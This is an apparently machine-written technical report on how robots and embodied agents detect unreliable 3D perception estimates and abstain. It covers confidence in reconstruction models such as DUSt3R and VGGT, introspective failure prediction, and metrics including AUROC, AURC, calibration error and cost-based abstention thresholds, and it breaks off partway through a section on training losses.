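# Abstention and Failure Prediction in 3D Perception for Robots and Other Embodied Agents

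## What a robot's 3D perception reports and what counts as a failure

A robot's 3D perception estimates depth, shape, object position, free space or camera pose from sensor data. A warehouse cart uses it to avoid shelves, and a robot arm uses it to grasp a cup. The estimates are sometimes badly wrong, and because most robots chain their software modules together, the planner receives the bad estimates along with the good ones. Two techniques address this. Failure prediction scores how likely each estimate is to be a failure, without access to the ground truth. Abstention withholds an estimate, answer or action and switches to a fallback, such as stopping or taking another look.

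Many perception models attach a confidence score to each estimate, and a higher score is meant to indicate a more reliable estimate. Whether anything in the robot has to respond to the score gets less attention than whether the score is trustworthy.

### From images to geometry

The simplest output is a depth map, which records the distance to the visible surface at each pixel. A point map records a full 3D coordinate for each pixel. Converting depth to points requires the camera's focal length, and combining several images requires the camera pose, which is each camera's position and orientation. Some systems estimate only the position and orientation of a known object. *Deep Object Pose Estimation for Semantic Robotic Grasping of Household Objects* (Tremblay, Xiang and colleagues, 2018) does this for soup cans and cracker boxes. Mobile robots often also keep an occupancy map, which marks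 the space around them as occupied, free or not yet observed.

Traditional methods for reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs match points between images, estimate the camera parameters, triangulate the points, and then fill in the dense surface. Wang, Leroy and colleagues (2023) argued in *DUSt3R* that each step adds noise to the next, and they replaced most of the steps with a single neural network. DUSt3R takes two images and outputs a point map for each, both in the first camera's coordinate frame, along with a confidence for every pixel. Networks that turn images into 3D points in one pass are called feed-forward reconstruction models.

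DUSt3R needs an extra alignment step for more than two images. *VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for that step with a network of about 1.2 billion parameters that accepts one to hundreds of images. For each image, it outputs a depth map, a point map and nine camera numbers (four for rotation, three for translation, two for field of view). The depth and point maps include a confidence for each pixel, but the camera estimate has no confidence value that could flag a wrong pose.

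The list of outputs is still changing. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) no longer predicts point maps directly, only cameras and depth. *Deep Prior Learning for Embodied Perception* (2026) adds a scale factor that converts everything to metric units. This matters for robots because DUSt3R and VGGT do not output metres. Robots are also starting to use these models. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026), for example, uses VGGT as the spatial foundation for manipulation.

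The confidence numbers are easy to misread. The VGGT paper describes uncertainty maps, but *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* (2026) points out that in the released code larger values mean higher confidence and every value exceeds 1, so they are not probabilities. *Trust It or Not* (2026) reports that confidence in DUSt3R and its follow-up MASt3R also has no probabilistic meaning and can correlate poorly with geometric error on hidden, reflective or textureless surfaces. A pixel with confidence 8 is supposed to be more reliable than one with confidence 3, but these values can't be converted into an error in centimetres.

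### How wrong is too wrong

An estimate is a failure if its error exceeds the tolerance of the task it serves. Take a depth error of 3 cm.

For a robot driving down a corridor, the relevant quantity is whether it can stop in time. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, works through the arithmetic for a mobile robot in a warehouse aisle. The stopping distance is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

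where $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay between sensing and control, and $a$ the braking deceleration. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.95 m. An error of 3 cm uses up 15% of the margin, and the robot still stops short of the obstacle. To do harm here the error has to be several times larger.

The same 3 cm error can make a robot arm miss its grasp. Tremblay and colleagues used a Baxter robot whose gripper jaws travel 4 cm in total, so the estimate of the object's position can be off by at most 2 cm to either side. A 3 cm error along the direction in which the jaws close brings a finger down on the object instead of beside it. The depth maps in the two cases could be identical, even though only one of the robots has a perception failure, and a benchmark that averages depth error over all pixels would then give both the same score.

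Whether an error causes a failure also depends on whether it persists from frame to frame. In *Calf-Integrated Arms for Bimanual Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*, Pan, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-legged robot with grippers that open to 4 cm, and added random noise to its depth readings. Grasp success stayed at 70–74% up to a standard deviation of 10 mm and fell to 54% at 30 mm. The drop is smaller than the gripper's size suggests because the controller re-estimates the target in every frame, so errors that average zero largely cancel. An error that stays the same in every frame would not cancel. The paper includes an example from a test of general-purpose object detectors in place of a coloured marker, where the centre of the detected region lay 13 cm from the basket's handle.

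Persistent errors can look like valid geometry. *Industrial Robot Grasping with Deep Learning using a Programmable Logic Controller (PLC)* (2020) describes a robot that performed more than 5,000 grasps at the 2019 Hannover trade fair. Like other cheap depth cameras, the robot's camera left holes in the image, and software that fills such holes can leave artefacts. In one failure, the filled-in depth showed a bulge on a flat object, and the grasp planner computed a grasp on the bulge.

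### One estimate, four steps

*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes a system in which you can follow a single camera frame from beginning to end. A small drone flies through dense forest at 1.5 m/s.

1. Estimate. Software turns the images from the forward camera into a depth map, and a planner uses it to score 78 candidate paths, each 5 metres long, for distance to the goal and cost of collision.
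2. Confidence. A separate network takes the same frame, plus the recent motion between frames, and outputs a score from 0 to 1 for how unreliable the depth is likely to be. (Here a second model supplies the number, and high is bad.)
3. Decision rule. If the score exceeds 0.5, the drone drops its normal plan.
4. Fallback. For 3 seconds the drone slides up, down or sideways without turning, because rotation and poor exposure are what upset this depth estimator. When reliability improves, normal planning resumes.

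Daftry and colleagues trained their score on a measure tied to the task, the fraction of paths that the perception system correctly labelled as safe or colliding, with a stereo camera as the reference. A depth error that changed no path's label did not count against the frame. With the check, the drone flew about 1,000 metres on average without a crash, and the check helped more where the trees were closer together. The team had designed the manoeuvres by hand for a few known weaknesses, and the drone flew on a light tether to comply with federal regulations.

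A system need not have all four steps. VGGT outputs only an estimate and a confidence. This is reasonable for a general-purpose model, because its designers cannot know whether the points will guide a gripper or a cart, and the acceptable error depends on which. Whoever uses the model in a robot then has to write the decision rule, and this step is easily overlooked.

Some systems use confidence to compute or filter 3D estimates, but not to decide whether the robot should act. DUSt3R weights pixels by its own confidence when it recovers the focal length and relative pose of two cameras. *3D Foundation Models Enable Simultaneous Geometry and Pose Estimation of Grasped Objects* (2024) keeps only the points in DUSt3R's output whose confidence is above a threshold. This filter changes the point cloud, but does not by itself make the arm act differently. It leaves a wrong surface intact if the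 confidence there is high, and where it removes every point in a region, other software still has to treat that region as unobserved rather than as free space.

This report uses "confidence-accountability gap", which is not a standard term, to mean the difference between reporting a confidence and having a decision rule that must act on it. The gap is widest when a system reports a confidence but no rule uses it. Part of the gap remains when a human operator or another module may ignore the rule, or when the confidence is always so high that it never falls below the rule's threshold.

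The closest existing terms to the confidence-accountability gap come from Or, who runs a company called STATE16. He uses "authorization gap" to mean that a model's high probability for an action doesn't guarantee that the action is safe. A "silent failure" occurs when a system authorises an action that is invalid in the true state of the world, or that the evidence was too thin to justify. By this definition, a robot that drives blind through an aisle has failed silently even if the aisle is empty. Both terms concern the action a robot is about to take, whereas the confidence-accountability gap starts earlier, at the perception estimate. A robot can have this gap even if every action it has taken so far was fine.

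### Noise, ignorance and ambiguity

Low confidence can have different causes, which call for different fallbacks. Computer vision commonly uses the distinction in Kendall and Gal (2017), *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, between aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise inherent in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty in the model itself that enough data can remove. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) gives an example of each for depth. The shadowed part of a scene is an aleatoric problem for a learned depth estimator, and an object without texture is an epistemic problem for stereo matching because it violates the method's assumptions.

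The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty works less well when the sensor data cannot determine what is there. Rabiee and Biswas class partial observability as aleatoric. Senanayake (2024), in *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI*, describes a Mars rover facing boulders with pits hidden behind them and calls its uncertainty epistemic. Both labels are defensible, since data from the far side of the boulders would reveal the pits, but another million training images would leave the rover just as uncertain. It seems cleaner to treat ambiguity as a separate kind of uncertainty, in which the input is consistent with more than one scene and no amount of training can determine which is real.

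Scale is the simplest ambiguity. If a scene is enlarged and the camera moves back in proportion, the photograph does not change, so a model trained on images alone has to adopt a convention for scale. A picture on a wall is a more awkward case. In the VGGT paper, Wang and colleagues show a photograph of an oil painting, from which VGGT reconstructs the painted scene in depth while DUSt3R outputs a slightly distorted plane. They count VGGT's answer as the success, which is right for someone who wants the painted scene, but the plane is much closer to the truth for a robot driving towards the wall.

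Averaging over frames helps with noise, as the simulated grasps showed. It doesn't help with the painting, where a robot needs a new measurement, such as a side view, a laser scan or a touch. Ignorance is harder to deal with on the spot because the remedy is more training, and until then the robot can only abstain. The VGGT paper describes its per-pixel maps as aleatoric, which means they were not meant to measure what the network hasn't learned. This is a reason for caution wherever a robot works in places unlike the training images.

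### Introspective perception

The idea of training one model to predict another's failures took shape in the 2010s. In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (2014), Zhang, Wang and colleagues wrote that vision systems "fail abruptly without warning" and built ALERT, a model that predicts from the input image alone how well another system will do on it. One of their test cases was camera rotation, for which they found no natural confidence measure in the underlying system; VGGT lacks one too. Daftry and colleagues applied the approach to a flying robot under the name "introspective perception"; the word "introspection" had been used in robotics since Morris's 2007 work on mapping underground spaces. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) traces how the definition widened from predicting that an error will occur to predicting its probability for a particular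 region of the sensor data, and applies the result to route planning. By 2023, Rabiee and Biswas were learning a distribution of errors, using disagreements between a robot's own sensors instead of human labels.

Zhang and colleagues argued that people can predict a system's failures without knowing how to build a better system, because knowing that an output is wrong often gives very little information about the right one. For example, a warning that a pixel's depth is wrong does not supply the correct distance. They added that the model predicting failures can use features, such as the overall look of the image, that are hard to build into the original system.

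It is less clear whether the second model predicts failure better than the first model's own confidence. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the system's own confidence often did better than ALERT, and a simple sum of the two beat both. But for depth estimation in the forest, Daftry and colleagues found that their network outperformed the depth estimator's own variance, which did little better than chance for the least accurate of their three estimators. *IVOA* (2019), which applies introspection to obstacle avoidance, argues that a system's inherent uncertainty is too limited a basis for predicting failure on its own.

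## How failure prediction, abstention and calibration are measured

Whether a second network predicts failures better than a model's own confidence depends on the metric, and common metrics can rank the two differently. Some metrics measure only whether failures get lower confidence than successes. Others measure whether confidence matches accuracy, for example whether estimates with confidence 0.9 are right 90% of the time. A third group measures what happens once a robot applies a threshold.

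The same invented example illustrates each measure. A gripper with a tolerance of 2 cm receives ten depth estimates, six from a well-lit bin and four from a dim one. Each estimate has a confidence between 0 and 1, which the designer would like to interpret as the probability that the error is within tolerance.

| Estimate | Bin | Confidence | Error (cm) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lit | 0.98 | 0.4 | success |
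| 2 | lit | 0.97 | 6.0 | failure |
| 3 | lit | 0.95 | 0.9 | success |
| 4 | lit | 0.93 | 0.5 | success |
| 5 | lit | 0.90 | 1.2 | success |
| 6 | lit | 0.88 | 0.8 | success |
| 7 | dim | 0.80 | 2.6 | failure |
| 8 | dim | 0.75 | 1.4 | success |
| 9 | dim | 0.60 | 0.7 | success |
| 10 | dim | 0.40 | 3.5 | failure |

### Ranking failures below successes

Failure-prediction AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen success. Any number that rises as confidence falls can serve as the suspicion score, for example 1 minus the confidence. Three failures and seven successes make 21 pairs. Estimate 10 has lower confidence than all seven successes, estimate 7 has lower confidence than five of them, and estimate 2 has lower confidence than only one. That is 13 correctly ordered pairs out of 21, or an AUROC of 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and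 1 is perfect. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of successes wrongly flagged as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the pair count.)

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it also works for confidences that aren't probabilities, such as VGGT's. A tied pair counts as half, so ties can lower the AUROC substantially. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested an image classifier that used its highest class probability as its confidence. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the AUROC was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.693 with 16-bit numbers. At low precision, many probabilities close to 1 round to exactly 1, which erases the order among them.

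### Abstaining below a threshold

A robot must decide whether to grasp, so it needs a confidence threshold. Suppose it abstains when confidence is below 0.70, as it is for estimates 9 and 10. One of those two is a failure, so abstention precision is 1/2. The robot abstains on one of the three failures, so abstention recall is 1/3. It answers on the other eight estimates, an answered share of 0.8, and two of them fail. The failure rate among answers is 25%, compared with 30% if the robot never abstains.

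With a lower threshold of 0.30, the robot never abstains, so recall is 0, precision is undefined, and the failure rate returns to 30%. AUROC is still 0.62 because the confidences haven't changed. A paper can therefore report a decent AUROC for a system that never abstains when deployed.

Jaeger and colleagues define precision and recall over the accepted estimates instead of the abstentions. Under their definitions, the 0.70 rule has a precision of 6/8 and a recall of 6/7. These figures are much higher than the ones calculated over the abstentions, although the rule's behaviour is the same.

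Precision, unlike AUROC, also depends on how common failures are. The 0.70 rule abstains on one failure in three and one success in seven. If those proportions held in a warehouse with 3 failures per 1,000 estimates, the robot would abstain about 143 times to catch one failure, a precision below 1%. Operators would probably switch the rule off. Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025) deal with this kind of imbalance in *Uncertainty in Action*, which tests agents that play Minecraft. Alongside AUROC, they report the areas under two precision-recall curves, one for identifying correct cases and one for identifying incorrect cases.

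### Every threshold at once

In selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, researchers usually plot a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is the failure rate among those answers. Researchers draw the curve by accepting the model's estimates one at a time, most confident first, and recording the failure rate among those accepted so far.

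| Answered share | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 30% |

If the score ranked the estimates perfectly, the curve would stay at zero up to an answered share of 0.7 and then climb to 30%. Abstaining at random gives, on average, a flat line at the overall failure rate, and *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this line as its baseline. The curve in the example jumps to 50% almost immediately because estimate 2 is wrong but has very high confidence.

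The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, condenses the curve to one number, and lower is better. *ShiftGuard* (2026) computes it as the average of the failure rates,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the failure rate among the $k$ most confident estimates. For the ten estimates this gives 0.25. Perfect ranking would give 0.06 and random ranking 0.30, so by this measure the confidence is only slightly better than useless.

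### Calibration of failure probability

AUROC and AURC don't measure whether predictions with a confidence of 0.9 succeed 90% of the time. The simplest way to check calibration is to compare the mean confidence with the share of successes. In the example, these are 0.816 and 0.70, so the model is overconfident by 0.116 on average.

An average can hide errors that cancel, for instance when a model is overconfident on some estimates and underconfident on others. Expected calibration error (ECE) therefore sorts the estimates into bins by confidence and compares the averages within each bin:

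$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of estimates in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that succeed, and $\text{conf}$ is their mean confidence. With ten bins of width 0.1, the top bin holds five estimates with a mean confidence of 0.946, of which 80% succeed. The gap of 0.146 is weighted by one half, because the bin holds half the estimates, and adds 0.073. The next bin holds estimates 6 and 7, with a mean confidence of 0.84. One of the two succeeds, so the bin adds 0.068. The remaining three estimates are each in a separate bin and together add 0.105, which brings the total to 0.246.

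The ECE of the same data is 0.116 with two bins instead of ten. Small samples with many bins inflate ECE, because a bin with only one estimate has an accuracy of either 0 or 1, which cannot match a confidence of 0.75. Comparing ECE between papers is therefore risky unless their bins and sample sizes are similar.

With 3D data, calibration can also be measured by distance from the vehicle. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Calib3D*, tested 28 models that label every point in a 3D scan as road, car and so on. They computed ECE separately for each scan and then averaged over scans. They also found that accuracy fell for points further from the vehicle, while confidence did not fall with it. A single ECE for the whole scan would not show where this overconfidence is, which matters because distant points are the ones a vehicle has time to react to. They proposed a correction that lowers confidence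 more for points further away.

A model can also have a low ECE without distinguishing its correct estimates from its wrong ones. In the example, a model that gives every estimate a confidence of 0.70 has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a language-model agent to state its chance of finishing a task, and the agent's ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. He attributes much of the drop to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds overall.

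The Brier score rewards calibration and ranking together. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c$ and the outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-y)^2\bigr] = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest when $c = p$, so stating the true probability always gives the best expected score. The ten estimates have a Brier score of 0.200, where lower is better, and almost half of it comes from estimate 2. The constant forecast of 0.70 scores 0.210, so the variation in the model's confidence improves the score by only 0.01.

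To see how the measures come apart, halve every confidence in the table, so that 0.98 becomes 0.49 and 0.40 becomes 0.20.

| | Original | Halved | Constant 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Mean confidence (70% succeed) | 0.816 | 0.408 | 0.70 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0.246 | 0.332 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.275 | 0.210 |
| Abstentions below 0.70 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Abstentions below 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

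AUROC and AURC are unchanged because the order of the scores is the same. But the robot with the 0.70 rule now rejects every grasp, and the robot with the 0.30 rule, which rejected none before, now rejects one that would have failed.

A fixed threshold can also stop working when a model moves to a new place, even if the model still ranks cases well. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained networks on X-rays from one American hospital, fixed a threshold for each finding there, and tested the networks elsewhere. At Stanford, one network detected 0.8% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42.4% at the original hospital, although its AUROC for edema was still above 0.82. This AUROC measures how well the network ranks patients with edema above patients without it, not how well it predicts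 its own failures, but a failure score can also keep its ranking while its threshold stops working. A robot that moves from one warehouse to another could therefore stop abstaining, and AUROC alone would not show it.

The scale of the confidences is easier to fix than their order. If you have ground truth for some estimates from the new place, you can fit a correction that stretches or shrinks the confidences. The correction doesn't reorder them, so it can't give estimate 2 a lower confidence than estimate 3.

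### Calibration of error size

Depth errors are continuous, and a robot may need an estimate of how large an error could be instead of whether it exceeds 2 cm. Some models therefore output an interval, such as "80% likely to be within 3 cm". Interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the intervals. Suppose the model gives all ten estimates an 80% interval of ±1 cm. Five of the true depths fall inside, so coverage is 0.5 and the intervals are much too narrow. With ±3 cm, eight fall inside and coverage matches the stated 80%.

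That match is weaker than it looks. The ±3 cm interval is identical for every estimate, so it can't pick out a bad one, just as the constant forecast of 0.70 could not. Interval coverage ignores how far outside a miss lies, and would still be 0.8 if the error on estimate 2 were 6 metres. It is also trivially high for intervals that are absurdly wide, which is why papers ought to report the width too. (Conformal prediction, which some navigation systems use, sets the width from past errors so as to reach a chosen coverage.)

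Calibration of failure probability and calibration of error size are separate properties. A model that assigns a 30% chance of failure to every estimate in the table is right about the failure probability, but its output doesn't show whether a failure means an error of 2.1 cm or 2 m. A calibrated 80% interval of ±3 cm doesn't determine the chance of exceeding 2 cm, since that depends on how the errors are spread inside the interval. If the same ten estimates were used by a cart that can accept errors of 15 cm, there would be no failures and a stated failure probability of 30% would be badly wrong, but the calibration of the intervals would not change. For a general-purpose model whose users have different tolerances, calibrating error size is therefore more useful.

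### When an abstention is warranted

Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that were warranted. The calculation above counted an abstention as warranted if the estimate would have failed. "Warranted" is also used to mean that the evidence was not enough to answer the question.

The same abstentions can score differently under the two meanings of "warranted". Suppose that in estimates 9 and 10, the two on which the 0.70 rule abstains, another item hides the front edge of the box, and the model fills in the edge from the usual size of such boxes. The box in estimate 9 happens to be the usual size, so the guess is within 0.7 cm, but the box in estimate 10 is not, and the estimate fails. The boxes in estimates 2 and 7 are in plain view, and the model gets them wrong anyway. If "warranted" means that the estimate would have failed, the rule has precision 1/2 and recall 1/3, as before.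 If it means that the evidence was insufficient, abstaining was warranted on estimates 9 and 10 and no others, so precision and recall are both 1.

Averaging over many trials doesn't remove the disagreement. Suppose a robot abstains exactly when the image is consistent with two equally likely depths. Half of its guesses would have been right, so its abstention precision can't exceed 1/2 under the failure-based meaning, even though every abstention was appropriate.

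The failure-based meaning has the advantage that you can check it against a measurement. Jaeger and colleagues argue for it in a related dispute, over methods that claim to detect a classifier's failures but are tested on whether they detect unusual inputs. They object that what counts as unusual is subjective, and that such tests reward a method for keeping a familiar-looking image that the classifier gets wrong. An unusual input may still be decidable, as when a strange object is in plain view, but judging whether an input is undecidable is also subjective, because somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. Under a strict standard, scale ambiguity alone would call for abstention on every depth in metres from a single photograph.

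Still, a benchmark that penalises abstaining on estimate 9 encourages the model to guess at hidden edges. In counting lucky actions on thin evidence as silent failures, Or uses the evidence-based meaning. That meaning seems preferable to measured outcomes alone when a test's designers control what the camera can see, because they know which cases are undecidable. For ordinary recordings, the failure-based meaning may be the only practical one. A paper that reports abstention precision should state which meaning it used.

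### The cost rule

The standard method for setting the abstention threshold comes from C. K. Chow's work on character recognition. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow derived the optimal rule in 1957, both for a fixed penalty for abstaining and for a limit on how often the system may abstain, and in 1970 he worked out the trade-off between error rate and rejection rate.

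The derivation for a fixed cost takes two lines. Let $p$ be the probability that the estimate is a failure, $C_{\text{fail}}$ the cost of acting on a failure, and $C_{\text{abstain}}$ the cost of abstaining, and let acting on a good estimate cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{fail}}$, and abstaining costs $C_{\text{abstain}}$ whatever the truth is. Abstaining is cheaper when

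$$p\,C_{\text{fail}} > C_{\text{abstain}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{abstain}}}{C_{\text{fail}}}$$

If a failed grasp loses the robot 60 seconds and a second look takes 18, the robot should abstain and look again when the probability of failure exceeds 18/60, or 0.30. If it treats its confidence as the probability of success, it should abstain when confidence is below 0.70. On the ten estimates, this rule leads to two second looks and two failed grasps, which take 156 seconds in total. Never abstaining and always abstaining would each take 180 seconds.

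The rule depends on $p$, the chance of failure before the outcome is known. If a box edge is equally likely to be in either of two places, a guess has $p = 0.5$, and abstaining is correct under these penalties even if the guess would have been right.

The rule depends on several assumptions, and robots strain most of them.

Above all, $p$ has to be accurate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the rule is optimal only with exact knowledge of the probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The model in the example is overconfident, and in hindsight the best threshold would have been just above 0.80, with a cost of 132 seconds. With the halved confidences, every estimate appears to have a failure probability above 0.5, so the robot always abstains and the cost returns to 180 seconds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive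 Classification* (2020) partly answers this objection by arguing that you only need to know which side of the threshold the probability is on. If the threshold for answering is 0.8, true values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A robot can therefore tolerate poor calibration far from its threshold, and ECE, which averages over all confidences, may penalise errors that never change a decision.

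Someone also has to know the penalties for errors and abstentions and put them in the same units. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that this is hard when the two penalties are physically different, such as a collision and a few seconds of delay. They describe two alternatives that don't need a penalty for abstaining. You can cap the failure rate among answers and answer as often as the cap allows, or set a minimum answered share and minimize the failure rate. A 20% cap on the ten estimates allows an answered share of 0.6. The paper proves that all three formulations lead to the same kind of optimal rule, a threshold on expected loss, and differ only in where the threshold falls. Choosing a 20% cap over a 10% cap still requires a judgment about how bad failures are, but engineers and regulators may find a cap easier to discuss.

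*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for abstaining vary from case to case. This suits mobile robots, since stopping does little harm in an empty aisle but can be dangerous in front of a moving forklift. If the penalty for an error grows with its size, the robot has to compare the expected loss with the penalty for abstaining, so it needs calibrated estimates of error size as well as a failure probability.

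The simple derivation also treats each decision separately and assumes that the fallback works and carries a known penalty. A robot that looks again gets a new image, but it may make the same mistake again. A robot that stops may block another one. The rule can be extended to sequences of decisions, but the threshold is then no longer a simple ratio of two penalties.

### What AUROC and AURC can hide

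Jaeger and colleagues criticise AUROC because it ignores how often the model fails. If estimate 9 in the example became a failure and the rest stayed the same, the model would have four failures instead of three. AUROC would rise from 0.62 to 0.75 (18 pairs of 24) because the new failure has low confidence and is easy to spot, so a worse model would look like a better failure predictor. AURC would worsen from 0.25 to 0.27, as it should. The difference matters in comparisons because some methods for producing a confidence also change the model's answers. ConfidNet, a network trained to predict another network's confidence, had a better AUROC on two standard image sets than a method that averages many randomly perturbed runs of the classifier. The averaging method also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better AURC. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommended AURC as the main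 measure. Using it, they found that none of the published methods they tested beat the classifier's own highest class probability across a realistic range of conditions.

Two years later, an overlapping group of researchers showed that AURC can improve when the ranking gets worse (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). In the ten-estimate example, moving the three failures from second, seventh and tenth place by confidence to fourth, sixth and eighth worsens AUROC from 0.62 to 0.57 but improves AURC from 0.25 to 0.21. This happens because AURC averages the failure rate among accepted estimates as more are accepted. A failure near the top of the list counts in every later rate, and it raises the early ones most because they are calculated from few estimates. In the original order, estimate 2 accounts for 77% of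 the AURC.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing by the total number of estimates instead. The area under the resulting curve, which they call AUGRC, is the rate of undetected failures averaged over all thresholds, and they show that for outcomes that are simply right or wrong it can be computed from AUROC and accuracy:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

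This gives 0.125 for the original order and 0.135 for the rearranged one, in agreement with AUROC. In their tests of 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets. In one CIFAR-10 case, AURC gave a better score to a method with both lower accuracy and poorer ranking. A handful of confident failures out of several hundred caused the difference, and their images were ambiguous or mislabelled.

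Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, keep AURC and show that it is an average of the losses, each weighted by $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of estimates with equal or lower confidence. The weights average 1 but have no upper limit. In a test with 10,000 estimates, a failure on the most confident estimate would have a weight of about 9.8 by their formula. Under AUGRC, it would count about twice as much as a failure in the middle of the confidence ranking. They also show that the usual way of computing AURC is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the sample grows.

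AURC's heavy weighting of confident failures may be reasonable for a robot, since no reasonable threshold will catch them. However, it also makes the metric vulnerable to label noise. Reference depth from a laser scanner or stereo camera contains errors, and where the reference is wrong, a confident and correct prediction is counted as a confident failure. It would be wise to inspect the few most confident failures by hand before trusting an AURC ranking of methods on depth data.

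A more basic problem with any area is that it averages over answered shares the robot will not use. Franc and colleagues note that AURC is the expected failure rate when the target answered share is picked uniformly at random, and nobody chooses a robot's answered share that way. In the example, the worst failure rate on the curve, 50%, occurs when the robot abstains eight times in ten. Jaeger and colleagues and Traub and colleagues both accept that an application may call for only part of the curve or a single point on it. For a robot with a known fallback, I expect the failure rate and answered share at the threshold it will use to be more informative than either area.

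### Pooled and within-group AUROC

The AUROC of 0.62 in the example comes from 21 pairs, each made up of a failure and a success. In 12 pairs the two come from different bins, and the confidence orders 10 of these correctly (83%). In the other 9 they come from the same bin, and the confidence orders only 3 correctly, which is worse than guessing. All of the apparent skill comes from the dim bin having lower confidences and more failures, so a light sensor might have predicted failures just as well.

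A pooled AUROC is computed over all scenes together, so a confidence score can raise it by identifying hard scenes or by identifying the wrong estimates within a scene. A within-group AUROC compares only estimates from the same scene, so it measures only the second ability.

Hathidara separates the two for language-model agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulator. Over all steps, a baseline that ignores the agent's confidence and uses only the step number had a better pooled AUROC than the confidence did, presumably because failed attempts drag on longer. Restricted to the first three steps, the baseline dropped to chance. Training raised the pooled AUROC of the agent's confidence in those early steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the variant. When he compared only successful and failed attempts at the same task, he found no significant improvement.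 The agent had become better at recognising tasks that it would fail, and no better at noticing that an attempt was going wrong. (In a second simulator, within-task AUROC did improve in the early steps.)

The same thing happened in the X-ray study, where Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a network's errors could be predicted from how much its attention map concentrated on the chest. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the pooled AUROC was 0.62, but the median within a single type of finding was 0.53. The pooled figure mostly reflected which types of finding the network had flagged and how often each type was wrong.

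Pooling also distorts AURC if confidence is scaled differently in each group. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that an AURC over pooled test sets, each with its own calibration, can differ appreciably from the average of the separate AURCs.

The pooled AUROC is still worth keeping, because knowing that a scene is hard is useful when the fallback applies to the whole scene, such as turning on a lamp or sending the cart down another aisle. Hathidara's trained agents show some of this benefit. The 10% of early steps with the highest confidence led to success 56–66% of the time, compared with 49% before training and about 20% for attempts overall. But a gripper choosing between two points on the same box needs confidence scores that rank points correctly within a scene, and a good pooled AUROC doesn't guarantee this.

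## Seven reconstruction models whose confidence understates their error

*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the confidence of seven models with their actual error on 13 datasets. The confidence of a feed-forward reconstruction model has no units, so the paper first derives the size of error that it should imply. Lower confidence tends to go with larger error, but in the median case the error is 2.4 times what the confidence implies, and the mismatch is usually largest where the confidence is highest.

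### What the training loss makes confidence mean

DUSt3R and its successors learn confidence as a weight in the training loss. For each pixel $i$ the network outputs a 3D point and a confidence $C_i$, and training minimises

$$L = \sum_i \left( C_i e_i - \alpha \log C_i \right)$$

where $e_i$ is the distance between the predicted point and the target point, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The first term makes an error more expensive where confidence is high. The second rewards high confidence, because otherwise training could shrink the loss by lowering $C$ everywhere.

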